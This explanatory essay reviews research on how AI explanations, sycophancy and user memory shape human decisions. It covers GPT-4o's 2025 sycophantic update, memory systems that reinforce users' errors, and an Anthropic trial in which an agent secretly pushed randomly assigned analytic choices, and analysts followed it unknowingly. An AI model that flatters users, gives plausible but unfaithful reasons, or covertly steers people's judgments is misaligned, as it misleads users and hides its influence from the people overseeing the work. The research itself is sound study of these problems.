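A larger experiment measured accuracy on a task similar to the income guess, though it didn't match explanations to individuals. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) preregistered their hypotheses and recruited 320 people. Half guessed whether people in census data earned more than a certain amount, and half guessed whether students would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. One group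 saw only the prediction, while the other three also read explanations in one of three styles, which were neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

People relied on the AI more when they read a neutral explanation than when they saw only its prediction. The extremely persuasive style increased reliance less, perhaps because its exaggerated language put people off. Accuracy didn't differ detectably between the four groups. These results didn't fully support the study's hypotheses that more persuasive explanations would increase reliance and reduce accuracy.

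An exploratory analysis suggests why the extra reliance didn't improve decisions. People who saw only the prediction followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Explanations made people less discerning, because they increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. However, the experiment had only 80 people for each style, each making 20 decisions. That isn't enough to reliably detect a gain of 2 or 3 points, so the result is stronger evidence against a large improvement than against a small one.

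Explanations had a clearer effect on people judging photographs of moles. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photographs, and the AI was right on ten of them. Along with the AI's prediction and confidence, some people saw a heat map of the important parts of the image, some saw similar images with the same diagnosis, and some read an explanation written by a language model. The table shows how each kind of help changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

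| Help from the AI | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations gave the best overall result because the AI was right five times out of six, but they also did the most harm when it was wrong. If people had responded the same way to a less accurate AI, written explanations would have beaten the prediction alone only if the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. With an AI that was right half the time, people would have done worse with either kind of help than on their own, and slightly worse with written explanations than with just the prediction.

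The quality of the explanations didn't seem to matter much to these participants. Three dermatologists rated how correct and informative the explanations were. When the AI was right, the advantage of written explanations over heat maps and similar images was more noticeable among explanations that the dermatologists had given low ratings.

### Does expertise protect people?

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care doctors, who did better. Their task was harder because they had to name the skin condition rather than choose between two answers. They benefited from the AI's help whether or not its suggestion was right. According to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), which covers the version published in *Nature Medicine*, accuracy rose by 17.7% with written explanations and by 25.8% with the prediction alone, but this difference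 wasn't statistically significant. The explanations did bring the doctors' confidence closer to their accuracy.

Xu and colleagues see this as a sign that experienced doctors can resist an AI's errors. But without the AI, the doctors' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so bad advice could have lowered their accuracy by at most 11.5 points. The untrained participants began at about 70% on their easier task, so their accuracy could have fallen much further. The researchers caution against comparing the two studies directly.

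Other work is less reassuring about doctors. The title of a 2026 paper by Chanda, Wies and colleagues states two effects: *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*.

Expertise made no clear difference in a field experiment on funding proposals. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), 72 experts and 156 community volunteers screened 48 entries to a global health competition run by MIT Solve, a platform for social entrepreneurs. Some worked without AI, while others saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject each entry, with or without a written rationale.

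The rationale made no significant difference when GPT-4 recommended rejecting an entry on objective grounds, meaning facts a screener could measure or verify. When the grounds were subjective, screeners followed GPT-4 12 percentage points more often if it gave a rationale. This held for both experts and volunteers. The mouse-tracking data are consistent with this, since screeners who engaged more with recommendations to reject on objective grounds were more likely to overrule them, particularly if they had a rationale to read. Screeners can check a factual objection against the application, but they have to judge a claim that an idea isn't original enough mostly by how well it is written.

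The researchers assessed the quality of the decisions by comparing them with those of a separate expert panel. In a later version of the paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), AI recommendations improved decisions both with and without a rationale, but adding the rationale brought no further improvement. In a newer version, which Wright (2026) quotes in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, only recommendations without a rationale improved decisions, and rationales led screeners to reject more entries that the panel would have advanced. In both versions, rationales made screeners more likely to follow the AI but did not lead to better decisions than recommendations alone. It is less certain whether rationales cancelled out the benefit of the recommendations, and the panel's decisions are themselves judgments about which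 ideas are promising.

### Why familiar reasons are convincing

Research from before chatbots wrote explanations offers one clue to why matching works. *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi, 2022) used experiments with 901 people to compare decision aids that were equally accurate but made different mistakes. Some aids failed on questions most people find hard, and others on questions most people find easy. Participants practised on 25 questions with feedback so they could learn what each aid was like.

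People rated the aids that made human-like mistakes as more accurate, although they weren't, and were more likely to switch to those aids' answers after a disagreement. Yet the aids that made unfamiliar mistakes improved people's accuracy slightly more, because they were right where people tended to be wrong. People seem to treat an adviser's similarity to themselves as evidence of competence.

In that study the AI really did judge as the user did, whereas an adjusted explanation only makes it look that way. This could be useful if the AI is strong where people are weak, because a familiar reason might persuade them to accept a correction they would otherwise reject. *Nudge-XAI* is a similar system that deliberately biases explanations to lead users to better decisions. According to *Should XAI Nudge Human Decisions with Explanation Biasing?* (2024), it helped users who followed its nudges,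 but it sometimes pushed people who distrusted the AI towards the opposite answer. The approach also depends on the designer knowing when the AI is right. If the designer knew that for every question, it would be simpler to show the AI's answer only when it was correct.

### Agreeable and faithful explanations

An explanation is *faithful* if it describes what produced the AI's answer, and *plausible* if it seems reasonable to the reader. Yang and colleagues' adjustment deliberately gives up faithfulness to gain plausibility, but explanations can also be unfaithful by accident.

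In the skin study, one model made the diagnosis and another, GPT-4V, wrote reasons for it. GPT-4V could see the photograph but had no record of how the first model had reached its diagnosis. When the first model mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, GPT-4V looked for signs of melanoma and found some. It wrote of one unusual but harmless mole, "The shape of one half does not match the other half." It rarely invented a feature and more often pointed to one that was ambiguous or only partly present. Someone without medical training had little chance of noticing this.

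A language model that explains its own answer has a similar problem. Lane and colleagues point out that the recommendation and the rationale both come from the same process of generating likely text, so the rationale may be a believable story that fits the answer. Such explanations can still have value. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations* (2025) tested 62 models and found that larger models gave consistently more faithful explanations. Some of the differences between other kinds of explanation were due to length. An explanation that mentions nearly everything will usually include the real reason, but the reader may not be able to tell which one it was.

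Experts can approve of an explanation that doesn't reflect how the AI reached its answer. An AI could base a diagnosis on the lighting in a photograph, for example, and then give reasons that a dermatologist would endorse. *T-FIX* (2025), a benchmark covering seven specialist fields, scores explanations by how well they match expert judgment and treats this as separate from both plausibility and faithfulness.

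Faithful explanations can be valuable because people dislike what they reveal. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders and used an AI's predictions of which borrowers would default. When an explanation revealed that the AI penalised borrowers who were women or not white, participants were more likely to overrule its recommendation, even though following it would have been more profitable. If the explanation had instead matched each lender's criteria, a lender who cared only about income and debts would have read about those, while the AI still penalised the same borrowers.

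The participants didn't always want to know, however. When their own bonuses depended on repayment, they sought out the predictions but avoided the explanations.

### How to check an explanation

One way to test whether an explanation is faithful is to change a fact presented as important and see whether the answer changes. In the income example, the adjusted explanation for the 55-year-old graduate gave age as the main reason. The table shows what the answer would be if only one fact about this person were different.

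| Change | What the explanation implies | What the AI predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the age score from 1 to 0 | Total falls to 0.375: under $50,000 | Total falls to 0.75: still over $50,000 |
| Lower the education score from 1 to 0 | Total falls to 0.625: still over $50,000 | Total falls to 0.25: under $50,000 |

The explanation fitted the original prediction perfectly but is wrong in both cases, and a user who saw only that prediction could not have found this out.

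The saver can test the peatland argument the same way. With the chatbot's memory off, she can ask again and say that both funds charge the same fee. If the chatbot still recommends the broad fund, the £70 probably wasn't the reason. She should try this a few times, since chatbots can give different answers to the same question.

A faithful explanation can still describe a bad reason, so people also need a way to judge the reason. They do this best when the explanation contains something they can verify. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from a model that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw only its predictions got 48.5% right, while those who also read its explanations got 72.5%, better than the model alone. The participants who read explanations accepted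 89.2% of the model's correct answers and rejected 47.5% of its wrong ones.

This result is quite different from those for income guesses and moles, most likely because of the kind of question. An LSAT question includes all the information needed to answer it, so a reader can follow the argument and find the mistake, which isn't possible with a claim that a stranger's age suggests a high income. Participants still accepted more than half of the model's wrong LSAT answers.

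Checking an explanation also has to be worth the effort. In an experiment described in Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, checking an AI's explanation of a text was as hard as doing the reading task unaided, and people tended to accept the AI's answer. Contradictions within an explanation are easier to catch. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, but that such contradictions could reduce reliance on the wrong ones. A false but consistent explanation would not give readers that warning.

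An AI that knows a user's criteria could make its advice easier to check by pointing out where its own criteria differ. It might tell the participant, "You would probably go by this person's age, but I gave more weight to their degree." Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) studied explanations that contrast the AI's choice with the one the person is likely to make, and found that they can improve people's own decision-making skills. These explanations require the same information about the user as adjusted explanations, but they show the disagreement that adjusted explanations hide.

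Yang and colleagues told participants how the adjusted explanations worked, then asked what they thought of them. For high-stakes decisions, 71.8% disagreed with the practice, 95.2% considered disclosure necessary, and 64.7% thought disclosure should be mandatory. Participants were more willing to accept adjusted explanations for subjective or low-stakes decisions, but still expected to be told about them.

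A notice that an explanation has been adjusted would give people a reason to be careful, but they still wouldn't know the AI's own criteria. In the income example, the participant would know that age might not be the main reason, but not that education was. Showing the AI's own weights beside the adjusted ones would give people that information, though it would also remove most of the reason for adjusting them.

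## What happens when an AI agrees with users instead of informing them?

A sycophantic AI changes its answer to suit what the user already thinks, whereas an adjusted explanation leaves the answer unchanged and disguises only how the AI reached it. If an AI agreed with everything users said, it would never correct their mistakes or talk them out of right answers, so in the accuracy model they would be right exactly as often as before. But they would probably feel more confident, and experiments suggest they would trust the AI more.

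Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count agreement as sycophancy only when the AI endorses something that needs correction or qualification. If the saver correctly says that a 0.8% fee on £10,000 comes to £80, the chatbot should agree with her.

### How training on approval rewards agreement

Chatbots learn partly from people's approval. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model writes replies to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Some of these signals reflect what users like. People often can't tell whether an answer is right, but they can easily tell whether it agrees with them. If they favour agreement even slightly, training can make the model habitually agree with them.

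People seem to prefer agreeable replies only slightly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded replies from three collections of human judgments that developers can use for training. When one reply agreed with the user more than the other, people picked it about 59% of the time in two of the collections and 52% of the time in the third. Much of this agreement was harmless because the user was often right.

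Chatbot Arena, a collection of public votes on replies from competing models, is more worrying. When a user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, voters preferred the more agreeable reply 23 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. In Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study diverse values, people slightly preferred the less agreeable reply. Whether a model learns to agree with users may therefore depend on who rates its replies and what the developer asks them to judge.

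Developers also use AI models as judges, and these judges can accidentally reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values that seemed likely to cause this problem, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had a Claude model write a grading guide for each. Their request didn't mention sycophancy, but the guide for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

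The researchers then trained copies of a small Llama model, some with these guides and some with guides that favoured the opposite of each value. After 1,000 training steps, the first group agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests and the second in 36.9%. The gap had grown throughout training, but it is still small and comes from hand-picked values. When they chose 20 values at random, the effects went in both directions.

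### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI said the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday, 27 April, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. The incident therefore doesn't show what effect the ratings would have had on their own.

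Before the release, OpenAI did not require new models to pass a test for sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said that the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and took it as evidence that the model was ready. User approval had also helped to cause the sycophancy.

*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the withdrawal, promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to offer more personalisation features. OpenAI acknowledged in its later account that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though at that point it had no evidence of a broad effect.

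Models released since then vary widely in how sycophantic they are. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"*, a news report, describes GPT-5 as significantly less sycophantic than GPT-4o, which it replaced. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, the newest from early 2026, on 3,298 messages written to invite unwarranted agreement. When the models had no information about the user, their rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 48%, with some Claude models near the low end. Developers can evidently train most of this behaviour out of a model, at least on a test like this one.

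### What the AI remembers about the user

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also gave each model a one-paragraph profile of the message's supposed sender. This raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, from roughly 22%. The rate rose in all 14 models, but by only 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus compared with 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made no clear difference. However, the people were invented, and the researchers wrote each message to suit a particular person, which may partly explain why only the matching profile had a clear effect.

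The models also agreed more often with users who seemed unwilling to be challenged. Without a profile, they agreed inappropriately with 34% of those users' messages, compared with 14% of messages from users who seemed open to disagreement.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested how real users' chat histories affect sycophancy. Thirty-eight US students each sent a chatbot an average of 90 queries over two weeks. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten everyday conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't even suggest that the person had done something wrong. The table shows how often this happened without any history, and how the rate changed when the model received a memory profile distilled from a student's chats.

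| Model | Sycophantic replies with no history | Change with a memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | No significant change |

For the first three models, the full conversations added between 2 and 12 points, much less than the profiles did. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise, which came with the profile, may matter more than the information the model has about the person. If so, a developer might be able to keep the memory and rewrite the instruction.

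A chatbot's memory can also keep a user's mistake without the correction. Suppose the saver once told a chatbot that funds with "green" in their name never own oil companies, and the chatbot explained that some do. If the memory system stores only what she said, the chatbot will carry her error into the next conversation.

In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) found that commercial memory systems can make a model more likely to agree with a user's mistake. They generated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception, had a memory system take notes, and then asked a model a related question. On moral dilemmas that GPT-5.2 answered correctly with no history, it switched to the user's wrong answer 5.7% of the time when given the full conversation and 41.2% of the time when given notes from Mem0. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate rose from 1.6% to 40.2%. The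 effect was much smaller on science and medical questions, where GPT-5.2's rate rose from 1.1% to 3.5%.

With Mem0's notes, the rate of sycophancy was almost the same whether the assistant in the original conversation had supported the user's misconception or criticised it. The rate fell when the user admitted the error, from 42.1% to 6.9% on moral dilemmas. Sycophancy also fell when the researchers changed a memory system to include the assistant's side of the conversation.

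The notes had just as strong an effect when the user had been right. With them, models correctly answered 72–87% of the moral dilemmas they would otherwise have got wrong. In terms of the accuracy model, memory made the AI more likely to follow the user but no better at telling when the user was right.

Moral dilemmas are a slightly awkward test because a person's values should sometimes change the advice they get. The saver's concern for the environment is a good reason to recommend the green fund. But her belief about what green funds own is a factual claim, and a memory system that stores both in the same form may lead the model to treat both as settled.

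### Why agreeable evidence misleads careful people

Batista and Griffiths (2026) argue in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that an agreeable AI can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly, if that person is wrong about how the AI chooses its evidence.

Suppose a hidden rule picks out some of the whole numbers from 1 to 100. The true rule is "even numbers", which fits 50 of them. A user suspects it is "multiples of four", which fits 25, but thinks "even numbers" is equally likely. She asks an AI for examples, and it shows her only multiples of four.

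She assumes that the AI is picking at random from all the numbers that fit the true rule. If so, a particular number such as 36 has a 1 in 25 chance of coming up under her rule and a 1 in 50 chance under the other. Each example therefore favours her guess by 2 to 1, and after n examples her confidence in it is:

2ⁿ / (2ⁿ + 1)

Her confidence in the wrong rule is 67% after one example, 80% after two, 89% after three, 94% after four and 97% after five.

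Her arithmetic is correct. If the AI had been picking even numbers at random, half of them would not have been multiples of four, and a single 10 or 22 would have refuted her guess. Five multiples of four in a row would come up only 1 time in 32. If she had known that the AI would show her multiples of four whichever rule was true, she would have learned nothing from the examples and stayed at 50%. Fact-checking the examples wouldn't have warned her, because they all fit the true rule.

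Batista and Griffiths also prove that examples chosen this way bring people no closer to the truth on average. Suppose half of users guess each rule and everyone sees one example that fits their guess. Those who guessed multiples of four become 67% confident in that rule. Among those who guessed even numbers, half see a number like 10 and rule out multiples of four, while the other half see one like 36 and become 67% confident in multiples of four. Averaged over everyone, confidence in multiples of four, the wrong rule, is still 50%.

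The researchers tested this with a classic puzzle. They told 557 people that the sequence 2-4-6 fitted an undisclosed rule. The rule was that all three numbers were even. Over three rounds, participants guessed the rule, rated their confidence from 0 to 100 and saw new sequences from a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. If someone guessed "increases by 2", a chatbot told to confirm the guess might show 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the true rule, while one told to challenge it might show 2-8-14, which fits only the true rule.

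| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even-number sequences | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To challenge the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The chatbot with no special instructions had much the same effect as the one that deliberately confirmed people's guesses. People who saw random sequences were five times as likely to find the rule. Most of them still didn't find it, but they were right to become less confident.

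The difference in discovery between the confirming and challenging chatbots could be due to chance. People who saw random sequences were also more likely to leave before giving their final confidence rating, which makes the 57-point fall less certain. The task was a five-minute puzzle in which nobody was attached to their guess.

Praise may matter less than the choice of evidence. A fifth chatbot was told to validate people's thinking enthusiastically, but not which sequences to show. Of the people who used it, 11.8% found the rule, no worse than with the ordinary chatbot. A saver who sees through flattery could still be misled by a chatbot that answers "Is the green fund a good choice?" with five true points in the fund's favour.

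### Advice about conflicts with other people

When a user asks an AI about a personal conflict, it gets only the user's account, which makes it easy to take the user's side. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 2,000 Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The Decoder describes one case in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The top human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

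Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either took their side or said they were wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. According to an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), one chatbot in the third experiment was told to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other was told to treat them as the reverse. The table shows the differences in average ratings between people who got the sycophantic AI and those who got the disapproving one in the first and third experiments.

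| Rating | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the AI's integrity | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | +13% | +13% |

The researchers also analysed messages that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. About 75% of participants who had received disapproving advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic advice. One reason may be that the sycophantic advice was less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

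Knowing that the advice came from an AI didn't protect people. In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a human had written the reply. Participants trusted the source more when they thought it was human, but the reply affected their judgment of the dispute by about the same amount either way. In all the experiments, participants had no easy way to recognise flattery, and many described the sycophantic AI as "objective" or "fair".

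These results show that the side an AI takes matters, but they don't show how much harm a sycophantic AI does compared with no AI. Every group received advice that took a side, so some of the difference may come from the disapproving AI making people more apologetic. Being more apologetic isn't always an improvement, since the chatbot in the third experiment condemned users whatever had happened, and some of them may have had nothing to apologise for. The imagined conflicts are better evidence of harm because Reddit users had already judged the person to be in the wrong.

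### How often it happens in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for more serious cases in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. These were conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which users handed over their moral judgments or personal decisions to the AI. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had Claude models rate the conversations.

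Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, which includes Claude confirming a delusion, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Each of the other two kinds occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. Sharma and colleagues point out that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases of the most common kind.

Moderate cases were more common, especially on personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for one of the three problems, compared with less than 1% of those about software. When a conversation risked distorting someone's beliefs, the cause was usually sycophantic validation and rarely outright fabrication. Users generally asked for this validation, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and then built on the answer.

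These figures measure potential harm. The researchers found signs that a user had adopted a false belief and acted on it in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018%. In an example of the second, a person sent a message Claude had drafted and then wrote, "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret following advice may never tell the chatbot.

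Sharma and colleagues examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, and to those in which they seemed to have acted on a false belief. Ratings fell well below average only when users had acted against their own values or judgment, which they often said they regretted.

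This is a problem for anyone who trains a model on ratings, because users can mark down advice they regret but not a false belief they still hold. The comparison has limits, since only some users leave ratings and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more challenging reply. But it is consistent with Cheng and colleagues' finding that people prefer an AI that takes their side.

A preference model that Anthropic had trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless replies didn't reliably correct for this. Such models are used in training to predict which replies people will favour. Sharma and colleagues used the model to pick the best of up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite problems of this kind. This made the problems neither much more nor much less common.

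### Supporting a person without endorsing the claim

People often need to feel heard before they will listen to criticism, so a little validation might help an adviser get an unwelcome message across. If an AI coldly lists a user's mistakes, the user may just switch to a friendlier one.

An AI can acknowledge how someone feels without agreeing with what they believe. In *Alignment Without Understanding*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) distinguish between uncritical validation of facts, of evaluations and of feelings. Suppose a man shouted at his sister in front of her children because she missed their father's birthday party. He feels hurt, believes she forgot and thinks she deserved to be shouted at. A good reply might be that it makes sense to be hurt after all the trouble he went to, but that he doesn't know why she missed the party and that shouting was unfair on the children. The AI would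 be taking his feelings seriously while questioning his account of the facts and disagreeing with his view that she deserved it.

Cheng and colleagues' first experiment suggests that friendliness and agreement have separate effects. The researchers wrote each reply in both a warm, human-like style and a neutral, machine-like one. Style made no detectable difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, so an AI can probably disagree in a friendly tone without weakening the message. But the friendly tone didn't make people more receptive to criticism, and in the flood-barrier experiment, adding warmth alone made the assistant less persuasive. A better test of the objection would add a sentence about the person's feelings to a disapproving reply, since acknowledging someone's hurt is different from sounding friendly.

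Warmth and sycophancy may be hard to separate in training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a finding by Ibrahim and colleagues that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. A developer who wants a kinder chatbot would therefore need to check that it still corrects people.

Leaving out the disagreement is still risky. Cheng and colleagues considered including neutral replies in their experiments but found that people often took them as approval. In an acute crisis, comfort and immediate safety may have to come first, as Sharma and colleagues argue. But the man who shouted at his sister isn't in a crisis, and if the chatbot offers him only sympathy, he may well conclude that she deserved it.

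## Can an AI improve a decision that has no single right answer?

Knowing a person's values should help an adviser most when a decision has no answer that is right for everyone. For example, a knee replacement would probably relieve a 68-year-old woman's arthritis pain, but she would need months to recover and would run a small risk of a serious complication. Exercise and painkillers would spare her the operation but leave her in more pain. Two patients with identical X-rays could sensibly choose different treatments, so even an expert surgeon can't say which is better for her without knowing what matters to her.

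### How patient decision aids work

A *patient decision aid* is a leaflet, video or website for medical choices like this. It sets out the reasonable options, including waiting, and gives the benefits and harms of each in the same form, such as how many people out of 100 have less pain after a year. Many aids then ask the patient to rate how much each outcome matters to her, for example by moving a slider between "avoiding an operation" and "walking without pain". Some show which option best fits her ratings, while others leave her and her doctor to work that out.

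Researchers judge these aids partly by whether patients who understand the facts choose the option that fits what they say matters to them. Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, published *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024), a review of 209 trials with 107,698 people. The table compares people who used an aid with people who received usual care.

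| Outcome | Effect of the aid | Certainty of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The choice fits the patient's informed values | 1.75 times as likely | Moderate |
| Knowledge of the options | +11.9 points out of 100 | High |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as likely | High |
| Feeling unclear about one's own values | −7.9 points out of 100 | High |
| Regret about the decision | No difference | High |

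If 40 out of 100 patients would make a choice that fits their values without a decision aid, the first row implies that 70 would do so with one. This is about the best available evidence that using people's values to help them find an answer, rather than to persuade them of one, improves decisions.

The lack of any effect on regret is a little puzzling, but regret may depend more on how a treatment turns out than on how well it suited the patient beforehand. The measure of fit may also favour the aids, because a patient who rates her values after using an aid may have picked up some of them from it, which would make her choice seem to fit her better.

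Unlike a leaflet, AI can forecast how a treatment will turn out for a particular patient. In *Comparison of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Patient Decision Aid vs Educational Material*, Jayakumar, Moore and colleagues (2021) studied 129 people with arthritic knees. They gave some of them an aid that asked about their preferences and used machine learning to estimate how surgery would turn out for them. Those who used the aid scored about 20 points higher on a 100-point measure of decision quality than those who got only educational material. But the comparison group wasn't asked about preferences, so the trial can't show how much of the difference came from the AI.

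A chatbot could go further and ask the woman what she hopes to do with a better knee, or point out that two of her answers conflict. It would also be harder to keep balanced, because it writes a new answer for each patient and experts can't check each one in advance as they can a leaflet. It may favour one option without anyone intending it to.

### An AI agent with randomly assigned opinions

In October 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published a randomised trial of how much such a leaning matters. *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) starts from the usual assumption that an AI agent writes the code and does the calculations while the expert makes the important decisions. The full paper, *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, tests that assumption on 50 professional analysts.

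The analysts worked for a fictional farming cooperative with a voluntary advisory service that about 40% of its members had joined. They had to estimate how much the service raised productivity and recommend whether to extend it to every farm or close it. The board wanted a gain of about 3–4% but had not said what it meant by productivity. The analysts could use Claude Code, an agent that can write and run programs.

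To reach an estimate, the analysts had to make four choices, each between two defensible options. The table lists each choice and the share of analysts who chose the option the agent favoured, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial.

| Choice | Options | Went with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating costs | 92% |
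| How to weight farms | Every farm equally, or by how much it produces | 90% |
| How to compare farms | Changes over time in enrolled and other farms, or their levels after statistical adjustment | 82% |
| Whose gains to estimate | Enrolled farms, or the full membership | 81% |

Some of these seemingly technical details depend on values. Suppose the cooperative has 80 small farms that together produce a fifth of its output and 20 large ones that produce the rest, and that the service raises yields by 6% on the small farms and 1% on the large ones. The average gain is 5% if every farm counts equally, which passes the board's test, but only 2% if farms are weighted by production, which fails it. Both figures are correct, and which one to use depends on whether the board cares more about its typical member or about the total harvest.

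A virtual coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each choice. Hidden instructions told the agent to treat that option as its own view, raise it when the analysis reached that point, and make the best case the data allowed. They also told it not to lie, invent data or hide unwelcome results, and let it change its position if the evidence clearly went against it. The analysts didn't know about this, and none of them guessed it, according to KIberblick's German report *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

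Across the four choices, the analysts went with the agent 86% of the time. They would have agreed with it about half the time by chance. So out of every 100 choices, the agent swayed roughly 36 of the 50 that would otherwise have gone against it, or 72%. This is also the paper's main estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 83%.

Having an opinion beforehand helped only somewhat. In 38 cases, an analyst stated a preference before the agent did. Analysts then switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed and 6% when it agreed. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the material and writing a plan. When the agent disagreed with two parts of it, the analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation".

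KIberblick reports that the agent named its option first in 77% of decisions, so the analysts usually had no stated view to defend. In 39% of decisions, they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. KIberblick compares this to *anchoring*, the tendency for the first number or proposal to pull later ones towards it. Anchoring may be part of the explanation, but the trial didn't randomise who spoke first, and analysts who spoke first may have been more confident.

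IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report, says that experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably protect people from being swayed by the AI. But the trial had only 50 analysts, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference between, for example, experienced and inexperienced analysts. All of them were new to farming, and nearly a third had worked in analysis for two years or less, so a veteran agricultural economist might have been harder to sway.

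### The final recommendation

The agent also favoured one of the two final recommendations, chosen at random, but had less direct influence here. When the agent favoured extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended extending it, compared with 36% when the agent favoured closing it. The paper estimates the effect at 17 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.069).

The agent still influenced the recommendations through the analysts' estimates. Once analysts had an estimate, they had little left to decide beyond comparing it with the board's 3–4% threshold. In an exploratory analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations to extend or close the service from the coin flips on the earlier choices alone. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. A manager who reviewed only the last step would have missed the agent's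 influence, because the analysts' conclusions followed reasonably from their own numbers.

The analysts' written explanations wouldn't have helped the manager either. Afterwards, they had to explain, without access to the chat, why they had chosen each option over the other. They remembered most of their choices correctly. 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Slightly more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

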